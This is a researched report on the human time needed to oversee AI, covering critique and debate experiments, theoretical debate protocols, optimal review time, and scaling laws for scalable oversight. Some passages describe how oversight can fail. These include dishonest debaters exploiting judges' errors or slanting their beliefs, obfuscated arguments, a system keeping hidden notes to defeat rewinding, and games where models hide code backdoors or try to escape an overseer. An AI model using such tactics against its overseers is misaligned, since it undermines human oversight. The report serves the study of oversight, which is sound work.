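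The second reader can also be software. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The automated check alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and using both would have stopped 943, so human review added about half a percentage point for commands like these.

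## Do debate and AI critique save human time in experiments?

AI can also help a human reviewer instead of replacing one. In experiments, this help has often made people more accurate, but few researchers have reported how long the judging took. In those that did, people spent 44 to 159 minutes per additional correct judgment, and in one case they would have done better to accept the AI's answer without reading it. The clearest saving comes from breast screening in Sweden, where radiologists with AI support found more cancers and, in interim results, did 44% less scan reading.

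### How the experiments work

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided. In critique, an AI lists the flaws in an output, and the person reads the list alongside the output. In consultancy, an AI argues for one answer to a question, and a judge decides whether to accept it, usually after asking the AI questions. Researchers often make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so that the judge can't do well by always agreeing. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks one. Debate is based on the idea that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side should have an advantage over an equally able opponent.

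One measure allows a rough comparison of the results:

minutes per additional correct judgment = extra minutes per judgment / gain in accuracy

If a debate takes 10 extra minutes (an invented figure) and raises accuracy by 16.3 percentage points, then 100 debates take 1,000 extra minutes and produce 16.3 more correct judgments. That is about 61 minutes per additional correct judgment, so debate saves time if a wrong judgment would take longer than that to correct.

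### Critique finds more flaws in the same time

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked annotators to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Assisted annotators also saw eight criticisms from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. Another annotator had planted a hard-to-detect flaw in some of the summaries. Annotators found it 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without.

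Annotators took about as long with AI critiques as without them, or slightly longer because they wrote more. If the times were equal, each planted flaw took 40% less labour to find with critiques. The additional criticisms were about as good as the rest. The person who had planted the flaw judged 71% of criticisms valid when annotators had critiques and 73% when they did not. Annotators with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

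Two years later, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring AI errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Neither result measures whether the critiques saved reviewers time.

Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer bugs that did not exist. The contractors' time can still be worth paying for if programmers would otherwise have to investigate each false alarm.

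### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In early experiments from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer debates. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words that only the debaters had read. Debaters could support their arguments with short quotes that the software marked as genuine. The judge questioned the debaters, decided when to stop, and lost a few points for each extra round. Most debaters were people, including 12 students from a university debate team, because the researchers wanted to imitate future AI systems that argue well. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as a debater.

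| Who argued | Method | Average rounds | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 2.7 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 4.0 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 3.8 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 4.2 | 80% |

With human debaters, debate was more accurate and shorter than consultancy. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour but report the length of sessions rather than the minutes judges spent. They describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, but debaters wrote more per round than consultants did. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average text per round gives about 3,600 characters to read in a debate and 4,000 in a consultancy, so the judge saved only about 11% of the reading, plus the time to write one or two replies.

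Debate looks more efficient when compared with reading the whole story. A debate session averaged about 1,000 words, which takes 5 minutes to read at 200 words a minute, while the story would take about 25. The researchers estimated that accuracy could not go much above 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Reading the story would therefore have taken about 20 more minutes and raised accuracy by at most 8.5 percentage points, which is at least 235 minutes per additional correct judgment. These figures leave out the time the judge spent thinking and typing. They also leave out the labour of the two debaters, who had to read the story themselves, so debate saves labour overall only if AI systems do the arguing.

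Some judges also stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had decided after one round, before either side could answer the other.

With GPT-4 there was no clear difference between debate and consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then found that human judges were more accurate with debate between AIs than with consultancy, and that the judges' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

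### Controversial claims: 11 minutes per judgment

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers to report how long judging took. The study recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. They decided whether a claim about the disease was true, heard from one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and decided again. Each task took about 11 minutes, whether they heard from one copy or two.

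Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates. If all 11 minutes per debate count as extra time, each additional correct judgment took about 159 minutes, or $53 at $20 an hour. Rahman and colleagues give a rate of about $16 an hour for the screening survey but no rate for the judging. Over 448 consultancies, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, so the 11 minutes spent on each produced no overall gain in accuracy.

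Debate therefore ended with 10 more correct judgments per 100 than consultancy, for the same human time. But the two groups of judges were not fully comparable. All 68 people took part in the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, and by then these people had practised on about seven claims. Their first guesses were only slightly better than the original group's, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

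### When the AI is usually right

In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), the AI gave its own answer, and people knew it was usually, but not always, right. This setup is closer to how people use AI at work.

In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first and then questioned a chatbot, taking about 7 minutes per question. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which works out at about 44 minutes per additional correct judgment.

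But the chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time, so copying them would have been faster and more accurate. People overruled 72 of its 192 wrong answers. Their overall score implies they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right ones.

Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for each of the two answers, as in a one-round debate. This made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

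Each participant received £18.16, or £4.54 per judgment. The four questions took 29 minutes, and the tutorial and the tests afterwards took 18 minutes each, so the overhead factor (total time divided by time spent on the questions) was about 2.2.

The second study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and researched it online for about 20 minutes, earning $17.50. One group also received an AI-written list of points to check.

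| What people used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, web research and the list | 73% |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer, accepted unread | 75% |

The freelancers spent about 1,700 hours and earned about $89,000 before bonuses, and their judgments were slightly less accurate than the answers they were checking. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since any detail that checked out may have seemed to support the conclusion. The list of questions may have failed because much of it was unhelpful. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

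In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they already knew and copied the chatbot's answers to the rest. This takes very little time, but it stops helping once the AI knows everything the person knows.

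### The largest recent experiment

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) analyses 507 human judgments from five experiments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Participants chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

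Among the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate and then answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 23 who changed their minds, 19 moved to the right answer. In consultancy, 34 of 80 people changed their minds, 18 of them to the wrong answer, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%.

Carro and colleagues report average pay of £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, but no minutes per judgment. Each debate had six turns of at most 100 words, so reading one would take up to roughly 3 minutes at 200 words a minute. At 3 minutes, each additional correct judgment would have taken about 18 minutes. If people needed 11 minutes instead, as in Rahman's experiment, it would have taken 67 minutes.

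The gain of 16.3 points probably overstates how much debate would help elsewhere. People began below the 50% expected from a coin toss, partly because the researchers had made the false statements plausible. After debate, they scored 7.6 points above 50%. Measured by that smaller gain, each additional correct judgment would take 39 minutes of reading, even if each debate took only 3 minutes to read. The final gap between debate and consultancy was 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15, so it could easily be due to chance.

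Taking the majority vote of three judges who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, but it tripled the reading. At 3 minutes per reading, an additional correct judgment took about 46 minutes instead of 18. Having groups discuss the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

The table compares the experiments in which time is known or can be estimated. It counts the whole session as extra time.

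| Experiment | Minutes per judgment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Minutes per additional correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 3 (estimated) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 18 |
| Recchia and colleagues, chatbot | 7 | 55% | 71% | 44 |
| Recchia and colleagues, web research only | 20 | 50% (coin toss) | 73% | 87 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 11 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 159 |
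| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 11 | 61.4% | 60.0% | No gain |

These figures should not be read as a ranking of methods, because the questions, the judges and the AI systems were all different.

### Why do the results differ?

Debate can help most when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. In the experiments with hidden stories, every quote gave the judge new evidence. The participants in Carro's experiment could not see any sources either, and most knew little about the topics. If the judge can already see everything relevant, debate can help only by pointing out what the judge overlooked.

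*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied such cases with AI judges, so its results don't include any human time. On programming problems and logic puzzles, debate helped in three of five pairings of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. If the same is true of human judges, they could skip the later rounds and save much of the reading. But Michael's judges, who could not see the story, often went wrong when they stopped after one round.

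Consultancy also does badly partly because of how researchers set it up. In Rahman's experiment, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer, and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. With about half of each, the average was 60%. A real assistant usually gives the answer it considers most likely, so its accuracy matters a great deal. If q is the share of questions on which the consultant is right, and people respond as they did in this experiment, then

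judge's accuracy = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

With a consultant that is right 75% of the time, judges would be right about 72% of the time. That is slightly better than the 70% they reached with debate, but worse than if they always accepted the consultant's answer. Once a consultant is right more than about 70% of the time, judges would do better to accept its answers than to evaluate them. Recchia's participants fit this pattern, reaching 71% accuracy with a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. The exact threshold is uncertain because people might trust a consultant more if they knew its record.

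The AI's accuracy also limits how much any method can gain. If its answers are right 95% of the time, even a perfect judge can raise accuracy by only 5 percentage points. At 11 minutes per judgment, each additional correct answer would take at least 220 minutes of judging. That can be worthwhile for a decision about surgery, but seldom is for a trivia question.

### Less reading and more cancers found

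The Swedish mammography trial measured both labour and missed errors in real work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to screening in which two radiologists read each mammogram without it. According to ecancer's 2026 report on the trial, interim results showed that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

If that means 44% fewer readings, the average fell from 2 per woman to about 1.1, so most mammograms must have had only one reader. At about a minute per reading, similar to the English specialists' pace, this saves roughly 15 hours per 1,000 women. The saving would be smaller if radiologists took longer per reading with AI support, but they would have to take 79% longer to cancel it out.

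Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, the closest equivalent to escaped defects here, were 12% less common with AI support, though the difference was not statistically significant. There was no sign that the saved hours led to more missed cancers.

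Together, the two results imply that radiologists with AI support found about 29% more cancers at screening. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so finding them could lead to unnecessary treatment. The saving in reading time does not account for the cost of that treatment.

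## How little human judgment could be enough in theory?

In the experiments with human judges, people read whole debates, but mathematical work on debate shows that a judge can sometimes read very little. A judge can settle a dispute about a computation of a million steps by reading 23 bits, which is less than three letters of text take up on a computer. However, the proofs measure the judge's work in questions rather than minutes, and most assume the judge never gets a small question wrong. For work that depends on human opinion, one published method could take 20 million answers to settle a single dispute.

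### Human judgment as a counted question

These results come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Researchers model human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers yes-or-no questions without showing how it reached the answer. They measure human labour by the number of questions, called queries, and don't count what the AI systems write to each other.

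The size of a problem, n, is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write it down. A quantity is constant if it is the same for every n, and logarithmic if it grows by a fixed amount each time n doubles. It is polynomial if it grows like n² or n³, and exponential if each extra bit multiplies it by a fixed factor. The logarithm of a million is about 20, because halving a million 20 times leaves roughly 1.

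Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and showed that a judge with polynomial time could use it to decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if the solution takes exponential time. An example is whether the first player can force a win in certain board games with far too many possible sequences of moves to list. Irving and his colleagues did not work out how much of the debate the judge has to read.

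### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, one debater (the proposer) writes out a whole computation and the other (the challenger) points to one alleged error. Suppose they disagree about the total of 1,000 invoices:

1. The proposer writes down the running total after every invoice.
2. The challenger points to one line, such as invoice 612.
3. The judge adds invoice 612 to the previous running total and compares the result with the proposer's next total.
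4. If the two differ, the challenger wins. If they match, the proposer wins.

The judge does one addition instead of 1,000. If the final total is wrong, at least one line doesn't follow from the line before, so an honest challenger has an error to point to. If the proposer made no mistakes, any line a dishonest challenger picks will be correct.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the problem and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. They treat a computation as a network of gates, each of which usually combines two bits into one. The judge reads the number of the disputed gate, then the gate's output and its two inputs, so

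bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

A computation with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits. One with a billion gates needs 33.

The same method applies to the judge's work, because weighing up a debate is itself a computation. The proposer can write out that computation too, and the judge again checks only one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that reading a small multiple of log n bits is enough for every problem that debate with an efficient judge can decide. They also prove that the judge must read at least log n bits if the answer depends on every bit of the problem, and that choosing at random what to read hardly helps.

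The paper concludes that a million-bit problem needs only about 20 queries, but this is the minimum. If judging the debate takes n³ gates for an n-bit problem, the formula gives 63 queries, which is still very few.

### When the steps depend on opinion

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extended cross-examination to work whose steps, unlike an addition, need human judgment to check. Its example is an AI system that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Paying an expert to read a whole contract for one training label would be far too expensive. In the paper's method, the proposer justifies every passage, the challenger disputes one step, and people judge only that step.

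"Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The number of human answers stays constant however long the contract is. The main condition is that the machine making the proposal must write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time, even though the human doesn't have to read it all.

People often disagree, so the paper also covers questions whose answers vary from person to person. Suppose the proposer, an AI system, reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study because of its methods and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree the study is flawed. If the challenger objects, raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

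The number of answers this takes is

answers = 192 × d² × log 100, where d = 150 × K

K measures how much small changes in human answers can affect the final result. If every answer became one percentage point more or less likely, the chance of a given result would change by less than K points. With K = 1, the formula requires about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute. At one minute each, that is 330,000 hours of work, or $6.6 million at $20 an hour. With K = 10, all three figures are 100 times as large. They are high partly because the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600 in the proposer's estimate.

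This is a worst-case guarantee, and the computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, so a practical version might need far fewer answers. But a constant number of answers can still be large.

People would answer these questions only during training. After training, the two systems would still debate, but the user would accept the proposer's output unless the challenger reported a flaw. A developer could therefore spread this human labour over every later use of the model, as it can with annotation labour.

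### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out the full argument can be too much work even for an AI system. In recursive debate, the proposer instead splits its claim into a few smaller ones, the challenger picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is easy to judge. For example, a dispute about a large code change could narrow to one function, then to one line, and finally to which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

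This fails if the challenger knows there is a flaw but can't find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. If someone multiplies two very large primes, a quick test shows that the product is not prime, but no known method finds the two factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest proposer can claim that the product is prime, split the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and say that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. After six such splits there are a million intervals, and a challenger who can only guess will almost always end up at one that contains no factor. Obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier experiments, so they are a practical problem too.

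In prover-estimator debate, which the researchers first presented in 2025, the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. The proposer splits its claim into smaller ones.
2. The second debater, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The proposer picks a claim for which it thinks the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there.
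4. A human judges the last claim.

In each round, the proposer gains only if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and it gains more when the error is larger. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The proposer will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split like this, the error is at most 1 point. The proposer therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that nobody can find.

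The added assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must have only a small effect on the main claim. Without it, a dishonest estimator could defeat a correct argument by slightly lowering many estimates. A conclusion supported by most of a large set of studies is stable, but a long proof is not, because every line must be right.

The method tends to reject unstable arguments, even correct ones. This is safer than accepting false arguments, but people would have to judge such work in some other way. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the main theorem defined stability.

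### Matching the number of questions to the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method for the same kind of argument. The proposer splits its claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. The challenger then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses, or picks one of the smaller claims at random.

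Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If most papers don't support the claim, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrongly counted, so checking one of the 66 at random would expose the false count more than a quarter of the time. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong one would change the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50.

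The researchers call this sensitivity ρ (rho). It is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the argument has d levels of smaller claims, one debate has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing a lie. The table shows this minimum chance for arguments in which every claim rests on 99 smaller ones and ρ is 4.

| Levels | Claims at the lowest level | Chance of exposing a lie in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance |
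|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |

Each debate ends with at most one question for a human, so 191 answers could be enough to check an argument with almost a million parts. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

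Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if human judgment is a black box. The judge and the challenger together must look up a number of answers roughly proportional to ρ^d, but the challenger can do some of these lookups by predicting what a person would say. With doubly-efficient debate, a human would have to answer only one question if the machines worked through every claim at the lowest level. Machines could conceivably do this for 970,299 claims, but not for the 90 quintillion in an argument with ten levels. Developers can therefore replace some human labour with computing.

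### Doing without a second debater

Debate works only if one of the two systems argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can rely on this and propose methods that use a single AI system. One of these methods applies to results that would stay the same if a small share of the human answers behind them changed.

If changing up to 5% of the answers would not change a result, the result can be false only if more than 5% of the answers are wrong. A judge who checks 59 answers at random would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, whether there are a thousand answers or a billion. The AI system also has to prove that the result follows from the answers. If a result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind can work for all computations.

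*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the human judgment needed by saving the AI system's state. The judge asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next, so the system can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In a test, the judge needed a median of about 76 queries to check results that rested on up to 67 million, but the test used an image classifier in place of human judgment. The method's guarantee fails if the AI system can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't restore.

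### From questions to wages

To turn these results into hours, an employer would need four numbers:

human hours = debates × questions per debate × people per question × hours per question

The theory mostly concerns the second one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100,000 debates, each of which ends with one question for one expert at $100 an hour (invented figures). If each question takes a minute, the total is about 1,700 hours and $167,000. If each takes an eight-hour day, it is 800,000 hours and $80 million. Deciding whether a study's methods are sound could easily take a day, but it counts as one query. The number of bits is an even worse guide to time, since 20 of the 23 bits in the example above only identify where the judge should look.

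The number of debates needed for training is also uncertain. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier theory largely leaves out how the debaters learn from the verdicts. They also show that, in some cases, a system that would make 10 mistakes while learning from a perfect judge will make on the order of 1,000 if the judge gets 100 verdicts wrong. With ordinary labels, by contrast, a system's error rate can settle close to the share of labels that are wrong. Spending less on careful judging could therefore cost more overall.

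Real judges make many mistakes, as they did in the debates Carro and colleagues ran, though those questions were much broader than the small ones in the theory. Even rare errors are dangerous if a debater can choose the question. A judge who would get 1% of possible steps wrong would be wrong about roughly 10,000 steps in a computation of a million. A challenger who can predict these errors could defeat a correct computation by pointing to any one of those steps. Asking several people doesn't help if most of them share the error, but choosing the questions at random would at least stop the debaters from exploiting it.

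A debater can also influence what else the judge believes, even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debater who rightly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. They propose looking for a consistent slant over many rounds, which means more work for the judge.

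Many tasks don't split neatly into steps. Before a debate about a research project can begin, for example, people have to agree on how answers to small questions would combine into a verdict on the whole project. Some requirements, such as not searching hundreds of subgroups for a surprising result, may not be written down. Working out these rules takes human time that the query count leaves out. *Debate is efficient with your time* also lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models would need as few queries as the theory predicts.

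## Does the burden rise or fall as models become more capable?

As models improve, each piece of work takes people less time to check, but the total can still rise because people use the models to produce more. In a mathematical model by Lijo, a tenfold fall in the error rate cuts the optimal checking time from about 18 minutes per draft to 6. If people then produce ten drafts instead of one, the total rises from about 18 minutes to 63. Reviewers save far more time when they can check a sample instead of every draft, or when a computer can do the checking. Computers can already check many AI-written mathematical proofs, but AI judges of research proposals still fall well short of human experts.

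### How long is it worth checking?

As models improve, fewer drafts need repair, which saves time. But errors become rarer, so each one takes longer to find, as with the catastrophes in Pong. Models may also produce more outputs, and longer ones, and harder work may require scarcer, better-paid reviewers.

Lijo starts with one draft that contains an error with probability q. A person checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, and the person is equally likely to find it in any minute they spend looking. After V minutes,

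chance of an error not yet found = q × e^(−V/κ)

Let R be the time needed to repair an error now and c the time it costs later if it escapes, so finding it saves c − R minutes. If an unfound error is there, the next minute of checking finds it with a probability of about 1/κ. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile as long as

q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ > 1

The person should stop when the left side has fallen to 1. Solving for V gives

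best checking time = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q† is the error rate below which any checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed, so q† is 5/590, or 0.85%.

The best checking time falls from 17.8 minutes per draft when 30% of drafts contain an error to 6.3 minutes when 3% do. Average repair time also falls, from 2.9 minutes per draft to 0.2. But checking time per error caught rises from one hour to almost five. The share of errors caught drops from 97% to 72% even though the reviewer spends the best amount of time checking, so a lower detection rate isn't always a sign of complacency.

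The table adds the other changes one at a time, and each row includes the changes from the rows above. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Change | Checking per draft (minutes) | Total checking (minutes) | Errors that escape per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: one draft, 30% error rate | 17.8 | 18 | 8.5 |
| Error rate falls to 3% | 6.3 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Ten times as many drafts | 6.3 | 63 | 8.5 |
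| Errors take twice as long to find | 5.7 | 57 | 17 |
| An escaped error costs ten times as much | 28.9 | 289 | 1.7 |

After the error rate falls, total checking time stays below its original level as long as the number of drafts grows less than 2.8-fold.

Errors might take twice as long to find because the drafts are twice as long. Reviewers then spend slightly less time checking in total, because looking for errors has become less worthwhile, and they miss twice as many errors. An employer who recorded only reviewers' hours would see this as a small saving.

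The last row describes a company that starts to trust its agents with more important work. If that work also needs a specialist at $100 an hour instead of a reviewer at $20, the cost rises fivefold again.

### Why a better model may not mean fewer errors

A reviewer who follows this rule stops when the chance of an unfound error falls to q†, however high it started. About 8.5 in every 1,000 drafts therefore go out with an error, whether the model gets 30% of them wrong or 3%. A better model speeds up the work but doesn't make the result more accurate until its error rate drops below q†. If the number of drafts grows tenfold, so does the number of errors that reach customers.

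Making errors easier to find does improve the finished work. If links to sources or automatic tests halve κ to 2.5 minutes, q† also halves, so half as many errors go undetected. At an error rate of 3%, checking time also falls from 6.3 minutes to 4.9. A developer who wants more accurate results may therefore do better to make a model's work easier to check than to make the model slightly more accurate.

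### When can people stop checking?

Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate is below q†, but someone has to establish that it is. If a person audits k drafts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. Lijo requires enough clean audits that a model with an error rate of q† would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − q†)^k = 0.05, so k ≈ 3/q†

With q† at 0.85%, this takes 352 drafts. If escaped errors cost ten times as much, it takes about 3,600.

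Even a model with an error rate of 0.085%, ten times lower than necessary, would still fail about a quarter of the time because at least one of the 352 drafts would contain an error. The audits also have to be thorough, because if they find only half of the errors, 352 clean audits show only that the error rate is probably below 1.7%.

Auditing still takes much less time than checking everything. At 20 minutes each (an invented figure), 352 audits take 117 hours, while checking 10,000 drafts for 6.3 minutes each takes 1,053 hours. As with auditing an AI judge, the time doesn't grow with the number of drafts, but each new model or kind of task needs its own audits.

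### Where the model breaks

The formula requires the reviewer to know the error rate. Someone who believes it is 3% when it is really 30% saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repair, but ten times as many errors escape. Including the time those errors take up later, each draft takes 33.5 minutes more in total. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses much less time, about 7 minutes.

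Lijo also assumes that errors stay equally easy to find as the model improves. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models' outputs are harder to criticise, although larger models are also better critics. If κ rises while q falls, more errors can go undetected in a better model's work.

Checking time follows the logarithm only if the reviewer is equally likely to find an error in any minute. The number of escaped errors is also not quite constant if reviewers stop reading as soon as they find an error. In that case, 0.60% of drafts go out with an error when the model's error rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more errors escape with the better model.

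Lijo's experiment with financial briefs also tested some of these predictions. The AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was told to count looking up one of a brief's nine figures as a loss of 3 minutes and missing an error as a loss of 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. When told a higher error rate, the reviewer checked more on average, as predicted. But in 96% of reviews it checked either every figure or none, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the errors planted in the briefs. When told that 2% of briefs were wrong, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews, and when told 10% or more, it always checked everything.

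The experiment couldn't test whether a constant share of errors escapes, because a full check of nine figures always caught the error. But it showed that review can be wasteful. The model that wrote the drafts, a cheaper version of Claude, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having the cheaper model draft and the stronger one review cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger one write the brief alone.

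The results are weak evidence about people, who are seldom given an exact error rate and a price list. The AI reviewer also corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that revealed it. People are less dependable, since some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study had evidence of a defect in front of them and didn't recognise it.

### When the system is more capable than its overseer

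Lijo's reviewer always finds the error if they look for long enough, but an overseer who is much less capable than the system may never find it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models oversee other AI models in four games to measure how the overseer's success depends on this gap in capability.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The chance that an overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H is

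chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 1 game in 11. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues then compared these with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, to see how much each role benefits from greater general ability.

They used the results to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only 73% of the time. The table gives the estimates for a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps.

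| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge would be right 50% of the time just by guessing. Success generally falls further as the capability gap widens.

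Assuming a fixed gap of 400 points is pessimistic if overseers improve along with the systems they oversee. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped attackers more than overseers, because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker attackers.

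The experiments did not involve people, so they did not measure human hours. A person's general ability stays roughly the same from one generation of models to the next, so the gap between people and models would keep widening. A chain of models could limit the human work to checking the weakest one. But the researchers ran only single steps and calculated the results for chains. They also told the opponents to misbehave instead of testing models that did so on their own.

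### What a formal proof saves

In mathematics, AI output grew suddenly on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

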